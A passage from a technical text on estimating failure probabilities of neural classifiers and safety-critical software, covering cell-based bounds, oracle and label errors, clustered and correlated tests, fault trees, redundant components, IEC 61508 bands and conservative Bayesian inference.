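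*SCARCE* adds an upper bound and rules for stopping early, based on a supermartingale, a quantity that is not expected to grow, like the gambler's money in the betting argument for confidence sequences. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies the stages to prompts for language models, with the severity of the response as the score. Prompts consist of separate tokens, so a small edit often leaves the score unchanged, which makes it harder to move towards failure step by step.

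The number of regions sampled limits how low the bound on P can be, however precisely the assessor estimates the failure rate in each one. Suppose the assessor draws k regions from the operational profile and finds a failure rate of practically 0 in every one. By the same argument as for k tests without a failure, up to 3/k of use could still fall in regions where the classifier always fails. With 70,000 regions, the 95% bound is about 0.00004, whether the local rates are one in a billion or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹, as Dong and colleagues estimated for one MNIST image.

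## Errors that the bound does not count

A confidence bound accounts only for chance in the draw of the tests. If the labels are wrong or the weights describe a different city, the variance does not include the resulting error, and more tests narrow the margin without correcting the estimate.

For three sets of points in a square, Zhao and colleagues published both the upper bound and the error rate on ordinary test data.

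| Dataset | Training error | 97.5% bound on P | Test error | Test error ÷ bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 0.0005 | 0.0049 | 0.0180 | 3.7 |
| Sparse | 0.0037 | 0.0083 | 0.0800 | 9.6 |
| Dense | 0.0004 | 0.0053 | 0.0079 | 1.5 |

All three bounds are below the test error, which is the share of test points that the classifier gets wrong. This is a problem because the test error also estimates P, without cells, weights or smoothing, if the test points come from the same source as the data that Zhao and colleagues assume represent real use.

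Chance could explain the smallest gap. With 1,000 test points and a true P of 0.0053, about one test set in six would contain eight or more failures. But if P were 0.0049, only about four test sets in a million would contain 18 or more failures. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the Siemens gap and a worse one for the sparse data.

Zhao and colleagues, and later Dong and colleagues, explain the gaps by the classifier's robustness, meaning how rarely small changes to an input change its answer. In the Siemens data, the plain average of the cell failure rates was far below the test error, and they describe the weighted result as a "middle point" between the two. For images, where small changes often alter the answer, the 2021 estimates were above the test error, at 0.037 against 0.024 for handwritten digits and 0.234 against 0.085 for CIFAR-10.

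A robust classifier can still be wrong. Zhao and colleagues give the example of one that classifies every picture as a dog, which is perfectly robust but useless. Low cell failure rates are therefore evidence of reliability only if the cells have the right labels.

### Labels from the classifier's own vote

A cell with a labelled data point takes its label from that point. Most of the 62,500 cells have none, so they take the class that the classifier predicts most often within them. With two classes, if the true failure rate in such a cell is p, the measured rate is the smaller of p and 1 − p. A cell where the classifier fails on 90% of inputs gets a measured rate of 10%, and a cell where it always fails gets 0.

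This could produce a gap like the one in the Siemens data. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the square, the true border between the classes is a vertical line at 0.500, and the classifier has learned a border at 0.518. It mislabels everything between the two lines, so P is 0.018. The strip covers four and a half columns of cells, each 0.004 wide. In the four full columns, the classifier gives every point the same wrong label, so without labelled data those cells score 0. The learned border cuts the fifth column in half, so only that column contains both labels. Its 250 cells each score 0.5, and the estimate of P is 250 × 0.5/62,500 = 0.002.

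If the classifier fails on most of a cell, taking more samples there makes a majority vote more likely to pick the wrong label, and a wrong label makes the bound too low. For example, if the classifier fails on 60% of a cell, the vote picks the wrong label 68% of the time with five samples and 98% of the time with 101.

Zhao and colleagues assume that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. Dong and colleagues concede that this is a strong assumption if there are "really bad failure regions", and suggest paying people to label inputs there. The assessor would first have to find those regions, for example by drawing voted cells in proportion to their weight and having a person check each label. If 300 checked labels are all correct, up to 1% of the use in voted cells could still have the wrong label (at 95% confidence), so the assessor would have to add up to 0.01 to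 the bound. Reducing this addition to 0.001 takes about 3,000 checks, as many labels as a direct test of the classifier would need.

People and automated judges also make mistakes. If an oracle recognises a share TPR of the real failures and wrongly reports a share FPR of the correct answers as failures, the measured rate is

q = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × P

Solving for P gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes for language-model evaluations:

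P = (q − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relation to adjust the acceptance limit instead of the estimate. The method estimates TPR and FPR on a small set with true labels. If an oracle raises no false alarms but misses half the failures, a limit of 0.001 on P becomes 0.0005 on the measured rate, and the tester needs about 6,000 clean tests instead of 3,000.

False alarms are harder to correct for when failures are rare. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.001, the traffic-light reader's estimate of 0.00085 would become 0.0018. To subtract the false alarms, the assessor must know their rate with an error well below 0.001, which requires tens of thousands of checked correct answers. The correction also needs an oracle that is better than guessing. The classifier's vote does not meet this requirement in a cell with 90% failures, because it accepts every failure and rejects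 every correct answer.

### Cells that straddle a class boundary

One label per cell is enough only if every input in the cell has the same correct label. Zhao and colleagues assume that inputs with different labels are always at least a certain distance apart, and they estimate that distance from the closest pair of data points with different labels. For the Siemens data the estimate was 0.004013, so they made the cells 0.004 wide.

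A cell that contains points with different labels counts as a complete failure. This rule has no effect until new data arrive, because every cell is narrower than the smallest gap in the current data and so cannot contain two such points.

The smallest gap also depends on the number of points. It was 0.0044 for the sparse dataset and 0.0020 for the dense one, a difference Zhao and colleagues attribute to density. Where two classes touch, no cell size is small enough to keep them apart. The assumption that classes are separated is easier to believe for photographs. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Yang and others, which found that the gap between differently labelled images was typically three to seven times the radius that robustness researchers use.

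A cell on the boundary can make the bound too high. Suppose the true border in the earlier example is at 0.518, the same place as the classifier's, so that the classifier never makes a mistake. The border still divides one column of cells, half of each cell in that column disagrees with the cell's single label, and the estimate is again 0.002. The method gives the same result for a perfect classifier and for one that fails on 1.8% of inputs.

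Counting all 250 of those cells as failures would raise the estimate to 0.004, which is at least cautious. Smaller cells reduce the error, since halving their width halves the total area of the boundary cells. However, more cells are then left without data, so more labels depend on the vote. Taking extra samples within the cells does not reduce the error.

### The spread of inputs within a cell

Zhao and colleagues draw test inputs evenly from each cell. If real inputs concentrate in one part of a cell, the measured failure rate is for a different mix of inputs than the classifier receives in use. Suppose half of the traffic-light reader's fog test images show thick fog, where it fails on 7.5%, and half show thin fog, where it fails on 0.5%. The average failure rate is 4%, as in the running example. If 90% of the fog images in real use show thin fog, the true rate is 1.2%, and if 90% show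 thick fog, it is 6.8%.

The bound can therefore be too high or too low, and more tests with the same mixture only measure the wrong rate more precisely. An assessor can correct for the mismatch if they can show that no part of the cell is more than c times as common in use as in the tests, because the true failure rate is then at most c times the tested one. For mostly thick fog, c is 1.8 and the limit is 7.2%.

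Small cells don't solve this for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and the tests change each by a random amount of up to 0.1. The chance that every change in one test image is below 0.05 is 0.5^3072, or about 1 in 10^925, so in practice the tester never sees an image with only slight changes. Dong and colleagues say that the distribution within a cell should ideally follow natural variation, such as changes in lighting, and that a safety case must justify the choice of distribution.

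Language models have the same problem with wording. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, separates how often a task occurs from how users phrase it. He cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing the format of a prompt without changing its meaning moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. This shows how much format can matter but not how often it causes failures, which depends on how often users choose each format. When nobody knows those frequencies, Zhao suggests computing the worst result over a set of plausible ones.

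### Weights that do not match real use

Developers often collect similar amounts of data for every category, so that the classifier learns them all. If an assessor took the traffic-light reader's weights from such a collection, with a third of the images from each cell, the estimate of P would be 0.015 instead of 0.00085. The error is cautious here because the rare cells are the difficult ones. Keeping the original city's weights would understate the risk when the reader moves to the seaside city, where fog makes up 10% of use. The gamma bound for the original city is 0.0035, which is below the point estimate of 0.0045 for the new one. With the new weights, the gamma bound is 0.0071.

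If a share δ of use moves from cell j to cell i, P changes by δ(p_i − p_j). For example, if five percentage points of use move from daylight to fog, P rises by up to 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002. More unlabelled records from where the classifier is used prevent this error, but more tests do not. Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting old data with the help of experts, estimating the profile continuously during operation, and running a detector that raises an alarm when the profile changes.

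Tests that developers chose to find faults are also a poor guide to how often software fails in use. Zhao recounts a study by Adams of nine large IBM products, in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Weighting the results can correct for how the tests were chosen, but not for situations that nobody tested.

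One product can also have several profiles at once. If 95% of the reader's use is inland and 5% by the sea, P for all users together is about 0.0010. A bound on that average is of little use to the seaside users, whose failure probability is more than four times as high. Zhao therefore argues that a claim should include the users, system version and conditions of use it covers, and the changes that require a new assessment. For a language model, these changes include those to the system prompt, the documents it retrieves and the filters around it. The proposal is a research programme, and Zhao has not tested it as a whole.

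### Tests that come in clusters

Frames from one foggy drive share the same road, camera and weather. To see how much information this costs, suppose n tests come in b clusters of m tests each. Every test has variance p(1 − p), and any two tests in the same cluster have correlation ρ. The total number of failures in one cluster then has m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

m p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) ρ p(1 − p) = m p(1 − p) [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

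The clusters are independent of one another, so the tester multiplies this by b and divides by n² to get the variance of the estimated rate. Since n = bm,

variance of p̂ = [p(1 − p)/n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The second factor is the design effect, a term from survey statistics. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size. If the 1,000 fog images come from 40 drives of 25 frames, with ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The images then provide as much information as 294 independent tests, and the standard deviation of the fog rate rises from 0.0062 to 0.0114. When cluster sizes differ, using the average size in the formula works reasonably well, according to Anglin.

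Ignoring positive correlation makes the bound too low. More tests help if they come from new drives, but a single drive whose frames have correlation ρ = 0.1 can never give more information than 1/ρ = 10 independent tests, however many frames it has. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same ceiling for people's comparisons of chatbot answers but finds hardly any clustering in the data, so testers need to measure the correlation rather than assume it.

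The effective sample size also depends on the quantity being estimated. In one experiment in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows of data were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for the 95th percentile. The relevant correlation is between the pass-or-fail results, which can differ from the correlation between the underlying scores.

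This makes it risky to put the effective sample size into an exact bound. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes this shortcut as only a first-order heuristic and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own failure rate drawn from a Beta distribution. For the daylight cell, with 1,000 passes in 40 drives and ρ = 0.1, the shortcut gives a 95% bound of 0.010. The beta-binomial model gives 0.0061, about twice the bound of 0.0030 for independent tests. Ten times as many clean frames from the same 40 drives would lower the beta-binomial bound only to 0.0024, while ten times as many drives would lower it to 0.0006.

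### When a long run of passes proves little

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study tests whose results depend on the test before. They use a model by Klotz with two parameters: x, the overall failure probability, and λ, the probability that a failure follows a failure. For the overall rate to stay at x, the probability that a failure follows a pass must be (1 − λ)x/(1 − x). The probability that n tests all pass is therefore

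(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals x, the tests are independent and all n pass with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. If λ is 0.5 and x is 0.001, 3,000 tests all pass with probability 22%, compared with 5% if they were independent, and 95% confidence requires about 6,000 passing tests. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, so software that fails with probability 0.0001 passes any number of tests with probability 0.9999.

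An assessor usually doesn't know λ. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who thinks the tests are probably independent but allows a 5% chance that their results are positively correlated. They compute the lowest confidence in a bound of 0.0001 that these beliefs allow. As clean tests accumulate, this confidence first rises almost as it would for independent tests, then peaks and eventually falls towards zero. It falls because a system with a small but ordinary failure rate is unlikely to pass a very long run of independent tests, but could easily do so if the results are correlated. For example, the tests may all have been easy, or the oracle may be missing the failures.

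The fall to zero depends on allowing λ to be exactly 1. If the assessor could rule out any λ above 0.99, then in this model a long enough run would restore confidence. The result is best understood as a warning that more passes cannot remove doubt about how the passes arose.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend the analysis to software that may have no faults at all, such as a simple reactor protection system. With prior confidence θ in perfection and a doubt φ about positive correlation, the lowest confidence in a bound b no longer falls to zero but approaches

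θ/(θ + (1 − b)φ)

For θ = 0.7 and φ = 0.05, that is 93%. No number of clean tests would bring this assessor to 95% unless other evidence reduced φ below about 3.7%.

For autonomous vehicles, Salako and Zhao find that a few isolated failures can eventually give more confidence than none, because they show that test results do not simply repeat. But each failure greatly increases the distance the vehicles must drive before the assessor reaches the required confidence, and consecutive failures increase it further. Negative correlation, where a failure makes the next test more likely to pass, had almost no effect on confidence after runs without failures.

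### Failures recorded without their type

A log may record that a system failed but not how. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that either lets a vehicle continue or intervenes, and that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Even a complete log can leave the type of failure uncertain. If the monitor brakes and no accident follows, someone has to work out what would have happened without braking to tell whether the alarm was false.

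The missing detail makes no difference as long as there are no failures. In the paper's example, the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that the monitor fails at most about once in ten billion decisions, and wants 95% confidence in a looser bound. After about 900 billion decisions without a failure, the monitor fails once. If the assessor knows the type of failure, regaining 95% confidence can take about 10 trillion more failure-free decisions, roughly a thousand times as many as an analysis that ignores the type would require.

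This is because a good monitor might make almost all its mistakes in one way. The assessor in this example assumes that each type of mistake occurs at least once in 10^15 decisions. If a good monitor missed dangers only that rarely, a missed danger would be 100,000 times less likely than a failure of any kind at the target rate, so it would be much stronger evidence that the monitor isn't good. If the assessor has to allow for a good monitor that never makes one of the two types of mistake, no finite number of clean decisions restores the lowest justifiable confidence.

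Leaving out the failure type can therefore make a Bayesian claim too optimistic, and more data may or may not correct this. Salako and Muhammad recommend analysing every possible split of the failures by type and keeping the lowest confidence. With two failures of unknown type, that means three cases. The exact confidence bound does not have this problem because it has no prior and uses only the total number of failures, so its coverage for the total failure rate does not depend on the types. If only missed dangers matter for safety, however, counting false alarms makes the bound too high.

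Salako and Muhammad do not model wrong labels or failures missing from the log. These errors affect the exact bound too. If the log omits half of the failures at random, the estimate of P is half what it should be, and a longer log does not correct this.

### The bound as a first approximation

Zhao and colleagues defend their method as a first approximation, and doubt that any existing method for neural classifiers is as rigorous with weaker assumptions. They may be right, but a first approximation should be close to the truth or at least err in a known direction.

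In the published results, the bound on the three sets of points is too low by a factor of 1.5 to 9.6, if the test error is right. On images, the 2021 estimates are above the test error. The bound also ranks datasets unreliably, since the dense dataset has the lowest test error but a higher bound than the Siemens data.

Zhao and colleagues also propose that reliability equals generalisability times robustness. They mean this as a guiding idea, but with the Siemens numbers it gives a reliability of 0.982 × 0.995 = 0.977, or a failure probability of 0.023. The published bound is about a fifth of that, probably because the cells mainly measure robustness.

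A direct test could have checked the bound of 0.0049. About 750 labelled inputs from real use, all classified correctly, would support it at 97.5% confidence without any assumption about cells. The same check for a bound of one in a million would take 3.7 million labelled inputs. The cell method is most attractive when failures are that rare, but errors in its bound are then hard to detect.

The approximation becomes more useful if the assessor sets a limit on the size of each error and adjusts the bound for it. For the traffic-light reader, the gamma bound starts at 0.0035. Allowing fog to make up as much as 3% of use, with daylight's share reduced to match, raises it to 0.0042. If all the images come from drives of 25 frames with ρ = 0.1, an approximate adjustment raises it to 0.0069. If the labeller misses a tenth of the failures, dividing by 0.9 gives 0.0077, more than twice the original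 bound. Even this is too low if fog makes up more than 3% of use, the frames are more strongly correlated or the labeller misses more failures.

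## From the classifier's bound to a safety claim about a system

After the adjustments for fog, clustered images and missed failures, the upper bound on the traffic-light reader's failure probability is 0.0077. Whether that is low enough depends on the consequences of its mistakes, which range from annoying other drivers by stopping at a green light to killing somebody by driving through a red one. Safety claims therefore concern whole systems, and engineers work backwards from the harm a system is allowed to cause to how often each part is allowed to fail.

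### Deriving a target for the classifier

Dong and colleagues do this for their underwater inspection robot. They begin with properties that every mission should have, such as keeping a safe distance from pipelines and other equipment. In a hazard and operability study, experts then go through the signals that pass between the robot's parts and ask what would happen if each came too late, had the wrong value or never arrived. If the classifier mislabels an object, object recognition can send a wrong value to path planning, and the robot may then steer erratically, come too close to the equipment or hit it. Possible remedies include acoustic guidance, keeping the largest safe distance when in doubt, and a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects.

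They then arrange causes and consequences in a fault tree, with the accident at the top and component failures at the bottom. Any one of the events below an OR gate is enough to cause the event above it, while all the events below an AND gate must occur. In the robot's tree, a misclassification leads through three intermediate events to the loss of a safe distance. Engineers can use the tree to calculate the accident's probability from those of the component failures, or to divide a limit on the accident's probability among the components.

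Dong and colleagues give no numerical limit for the robot. They would like to compare it with human divers and remote operators, but there is too little data on how often those fail. Their analysis also covers only classification, and leaves the robot's location, the timing of detection and object tracking for later.

Invented numbers can illustrate the calculation for the car. Suppose the car is allowed to hit crossing traffic at no more than one traffic light in 100,000 (0.00001). A collision happens if the brakes fail, or if the reader gives a wrong label and a separate detector misses the traffic. (For simplicity, every wrong label counts as dangerous.) The engineers allow 0.000001 for the brakes, which leaves 0.000009 for the reader and detector together. If the detector misses the traffic in 1% of the cases the reader gets wrong, the reader's target is 0.000009/0.01 = 0.0009. The reader's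 estimate of 0.00085 meets this target, but its gamma bound of 0.0035 does not, even before the adjustments.

The 1% has to apply to the lights that the reader misreads, which are mostly at night and in fog. If the detector misses 10% of the traffic at those lights, the reader's target falls to 0.00009, however good the detector is in daylight.

### Components in series

Components are in series if the failure of any one of them causes the system to fail. The system's failure probability is then at most the sum of the components' failure probabilities, whether or not they fail independently. Adding the components' upper bounds gives an upper bound for the system, provided that all the component bounds hold at once. With ten components, the Bonferroni correction requires 99.5% confidence in each bound for 95% confidence overall.

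If each component passes n tests without a failure, its 99.5% bound is about 5.3/n, and the ten bounds add up to 53/n. This sum is far too cautious, as the Bonferroni sum was for the 100 clean cells. By the argument behind Buehler's bound, the expected number of failures across all ten test campaigns is at most 3.0 at 95% confidence, so the ten failure probabilities add up to at most 3/n. With 3,000 tests per component, the bound for the system is 0.0010 instead of 0.018. The campaigns must be independent, and the testers must give each component the inputs it would receive inside the system.

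### Redundant components

A redundant design fails only when several components fail together. Suppose a second company builds a traffic-light reader with the same failure rates as the first (0, 0.005 and 0.04), and the car goes wrong only if both readers do. If they failed independently, the probability would be 0.00085², or about 0.0000007. But suppose they fail independently only within each cell. The probability that both fail is then

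Σ w_i p_i² = 0.09 × 0.005² + 0.01 × 0.04² = 0.000018

This is 25 times as high. If one reader makes a mistake, the image is more likely to show fog, where the other reader often fails too.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe the same effect in programs written by separate teams. Some inputs are harder for every team, so even programs with nothing else in common tend to fail on the same inputs. Experiments confirm this, the best-known being Knight and Leveson's, in which 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed on 0.07% of them on average. Far more of these failures coincided than would have if the versions had failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that separate versions do make a system more reliable, but much less so than they would if their failures were independent.

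Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculate how much a system's failure probability depends on the assumption that its versions fail independently. Three versions of a program each fail with probability p = 10⁻⁶ per run, and the system fails when at least two of them do. If the failures are independent, the system's failure probability is 3p² − 2p³, or about 3 × 10⁻¹², per run. At one run per second, that is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, they say, it could be anything from 0 to about 0.01 per hour. The correct maximum is half that, because every system failure requires at least two version failures, but the range is still too wide to be of much use to an assessor.

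Testing can't settle the question either. Suppose each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together about once in ten million hours. Independence would predict a joint failure only about once in ten billion hours. A test lasting 100 years would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently.

### Three language models and a vote

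In November 2026, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (*More Agents, More Reliable?*) studied redundancy in a system of language models that looks up a chemical on the European Chemicals Agency's website and returns its official hazard statements. Three models read the same saved page, and the system keeps each statement that at least two of them report. An answer counts as correct only if it contains exactly the statements on the agency's page.

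Tunctürk and colleagues chose nine substances and gave each to every model ten times. Two of the substances have a single hazard statement and seven have more. They assumed, without measuring it, that substances with one statement make up 20% of use and the others 80%. Three calls were lost to server errors, which left 267 answers. No model failed on the substances with one statement. The table gives the failures on the other seven and the estimated failure probability for the whole profile.

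| Configuration | Failures | Estimate, each run counted separately | Estimate, each substance counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.0005–0.036 | 0.004–0.335 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 | 0.082–0.126 | 0.119–0.418 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 0.339–0.377 | 0.327–0.564 |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | | 0.036–0.062 | 0.048–0.407 |

The intervals are ranges of the posterior mean over HIP-LLM's set of priors, and they leave out the sampling error.

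By this calculation, the vote is much better than the two weaker models but no better than GPT-5-mini alone. If the two weaker models fail independently, both fail on about 0.10 × 0.43 = 4.3% of the harder substances, and they then outvote GPT-5-mini. The calculation also allows for a fault in the voting program, which adds directly to the system's failure probability however many models vote. If the voting program failed on 5% of uses, the interval would be 0.083 to 0.108, about the same as for Gemini alone.

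The actual votes went better than calculated. Only one of the 70 votes on the harder substances failed, because a server error had left only two answers and one of them omitted a statement. The two weaker models were expected to fail together about three times but never did. This is weak evidence that their failures are unrelated, because Gemini failed on only one of the seven substances and Qwen on three. If those substances were chosen at random, the two models would have none in common with probability 4/7.

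Ten runs on one substance are hardly independent, so Tunctürk and colleagues repeated the analysis with each substance counted once. The upper end of GPT-5-mini's interval rose from 0.036 to 0.335, and the intervals for the vote and for GPT-5-mini then overlapped almost completely, so the study can't show whether the vote is better than its best member. An exact 95% confidence bound rises in the same way, from 4.2% for seventy tests without a failure to 35% for seven. Even the 35% bound assumes that the seven substances are a random sample from real use.

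### Surviving many uses

People who rely on a system usually want to know how likely it is to work throughout a journey or a year. If the uses are independent, the chance of N uses without a failure is

(1 − P)^N ≈ e^(−NP)

An upper bound on P gives a lower bound, with the same confidence, on the chance of making no mistakes over a given number of inputs. The traffic-light reader has a 43% chance of reading 1,000 lights without a mistake if P equals the estimate of 0.00085, and a 3% chance if P equals the gamma bound of 0.0035. For that chance to be 99%, P would have to be about 0.00001.

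Tunctürk and colleagues make the same conversion for ten uses. Counting each run separately, they get a chance of 69% to 99.5% for GPT-5-mini and 53% to 70% for the vote.

A Bayesian assessor should average the chance of survival over the posterior instead of inserting the mean of P. Inserting the mean never overstates that chance, but it can greatly understate it. Suppose P is equally likely to be 0 or 0.01. Inserting the mean, 0.005, gives a 0.7% chance of surviving 1,000 uses. The actual chance is about 50%, because there is a 50% chance that P is 0 and the system never fails.

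Even a very strict requirement can leave an appreciable chance of failure when a system is used many times. For civil aircraft, the usual limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini point out that 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from a single critical system, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

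### The bands of IEC 61508

IEC 61508, a general international standard for the safety of electronic systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SIL). *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) lists each level's band of failure probability for functions that act on demand. The last two columns add the number of failure-free tests that would show P to be below each band's upper end.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Clean tests, 95% confidence | Clean tests, 99% confidence |
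|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 29 | 44 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The traffic-light reader's bound of 0.0077 lies in the band for SIL 2, but that doesn't make the car a SIL 2 system. The band applies to the failure probability of the whole safety function, including the brakes and everything else, and the standard also has rules for how a company develops its software. The figure in the standard is an average meant mainly for hardware, which wears out between inspections and then gets repaired. The usual model for software instead has the same failure probability on every demand, as *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* explains.

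According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at SIL 4 but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The aviation standard DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from a program's structure or its rate of detected defects, because no available method gave trustworthy results.

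### The limits of testing

Even 46,050 tests are feasible for many systems, but testing becomes difficult at failure rates such as one failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli consider a system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait on average over a million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't get around this, since the remaining faults show up more and more rarely. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the program's average time between failures at that point. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Butler and Finelli extended the trend in six other programs to a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour and estimated that finding the last fault alone would take 19 to 66 years,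 even with tests running 1,000 times faster than real use.

Littlewood and Strigini also state the problem as a prediction. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t = t₀, so the assessor must observe a billion hours without a failure to have even odds of another billion. The same holds for separate tests. Under a uniform prior, 3,000 tests without a failure give a 50% chance that the next 3,000 uses will also be free of failures.

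An image classifier can process a thousand images a second, so the three billion failure-free tests needed for a bound of 10⁻⁹ per image would take only 35 days. But somebody also has to find three billion images that represent real use and determine the correct label for each. Butler and Finelli already noted that testers must check each answer as well as run the program, and for classifiers this checking has become the main obstacle.

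### Conservative Bayesian inference

If tests can't provide enough evidence, the rest must come from what the assessor knew beforehand. Specifying a full prior distribution takes more detail than most experts can honestly give. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts instead from a single claim that an expert believes but is not certain of. Conservative Bayesian inference, which grew out of such work, considers every prior that agrees with the expert's stated belief and uses the one that gives the worst result.

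Suppose an expert is 90% sure that P is at most 0.0001, and the customer wants 95% confidence that P is at most 0.001. Clean tests speak for low values of P, so the worst prior makes the good values as high as possible and the bad ones as low as possible. It puts the 90% at exactly 0.0001 and the remaining 10% just above 0.001. After n clean tests, the confidence that P is at most 0.001 is then

0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

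This reaches 95% after 830 tests, compared with 2,995 for the bound without a prior. After 3,000 tests it is 99.3%.

But if the customer wants P to be at most 0.0001, the same figure that the expert named, the confidence stays at 90% however many tests pass. The worst prior then puts the 90% at 0.0001 and the 10% just above it, and testing can't distinguish the two. After a single failure, the lowest possible confidence drops to 0, even for the looser claim, because the expert's belief allows a 90% probability that P is exactly 0, and a failure rules this out. To avoid that, the assessor needs a further belief, such as a smallest plausible failure rate.

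The expert's 90% also needs a basis, which could be the developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini explain that if n earlier products all met the goal, and the assessor started with no opinion, the chance that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes would therefore justify 90%. But showing that one product has a P of at most 0.0001 takes about 30,000 uses without a failure. The developer would need that evidence for all eight products, and the new product would have to resemble them. Littlewood and Strigini therefore expect only a modest gain from combining a good record with failure-free tests.

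In a talk on inevitable doubt, Strigini (2025) says that the main benefit of writing out such arguments is to expose unsupported claims. In the 1980s, Littlewood asked how Airbus had turned a requirement of 10⁻⁹ into a claimed fact. Strigini adds that a similar claim can sometimes be proved right, but usually only after someone has made it more modest and found the evidence the argument turned out to need.

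### Evidence from proof

A proof can justify the much stronger belief that a program never fails. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure of this, and the program has then passed n tests. In the remaining 1% of cases, P could be anything. If it were high, the program would probably have failed a test, and if it were very low, the program would probably survive the next n uses as well. Even with the worst value in between, the overall chance of a failure in the next n uses is only about 0.25%, compared with 50% without the proof.

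Littlewood and Strigini see two weaknesses in proof. A person or program can make a mistake in a proof, and a faulty proof can't be used to infer the true failure rate. Even a correct proof applies only to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. A reactor trip program can be proved to react to every temperature above a limit, but the proof doesn't help if the sensor is in the wrong place.

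The approach has a more basic problem for neural classifiers. Hardly anyone would believe that an image classifier never makes a mistake, and "never mislabels a red light" has no formal definition that a solver could check. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) also consider exact verification infeasible for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. Proofs are more useful for parts of the input space, where they remove cells from the weighted sum, as in DiSE.

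### Scenario tests and simulators

Developers of autonomous vehicles face the same limits, since it can take millions or billions of miles of driving to show that a car seldom crashes. Many therefore prefer to test chosen situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, mostly in simulators. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, object that such testing has no clear stopping point. A developer who has covered every type of scenario on a list still doesn't know how likely the car is to fail on its next trip.

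The probability of failure per scenario can be defined as a weighted sum, with types of scenario as cells and their frequencies on the road as weights. The methods for classifiers then apply, but only if the developer knows the weights and can correct for how the tests within each type were chosen.

They also ask which kind of testing makes a car safer when developers fix the faults they find. The answer depends on where the faults are. Suppose the traffic-light reader's only fault affects 4% of fog images. If the testers draw 3,000 images from the operational profile, they have a 30% chance of missing the fault. If they draw 1,000 images from each cell, they are practically certain to find it. Now suppose the only fault affects one daylight image in 1,000. The testers then have a 7% chance of missing it if they draw from the profile, and a 37% chance if they draw equally from each cell.

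A safety claim based on simulated tests also depends on how well the simulator matches the road. In an invented example by Zhao and colleagues, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The example requires 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but the confidence is only 83%. After improvements, the simulator gives an estimate of 2.9% and just passes. The developer then simulates 50,000 scenarios and gets an estimate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.7% to 3.0%.

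That narrow interval describes the simulator. The rate on the road could still differ by a percentage point or more, and a bound for the car has to include this gap. The check is also of little use for rare failures. If the true rate were 0.001, the 500 road scenarios would contain no failure 61% of the time, and a simulator that never produced a failure would then match them perfectly. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining the comparison with evidence about the simulator's physics and development, but they leave the method for later work.

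### Doubt about the assumptions

Every bound depends on assumptions about the weights, the labels, the independence of the tests and perhaps a simulator. Suppose an assessor calculates a 95% bound but sees a 10% chance that one of these assumptions is badly wrong. If the assumptions hold, the bound is too low in 5% of campaigns. If they don't, it might be too low every time. Before testing, the total risk is therefore up to

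0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.145

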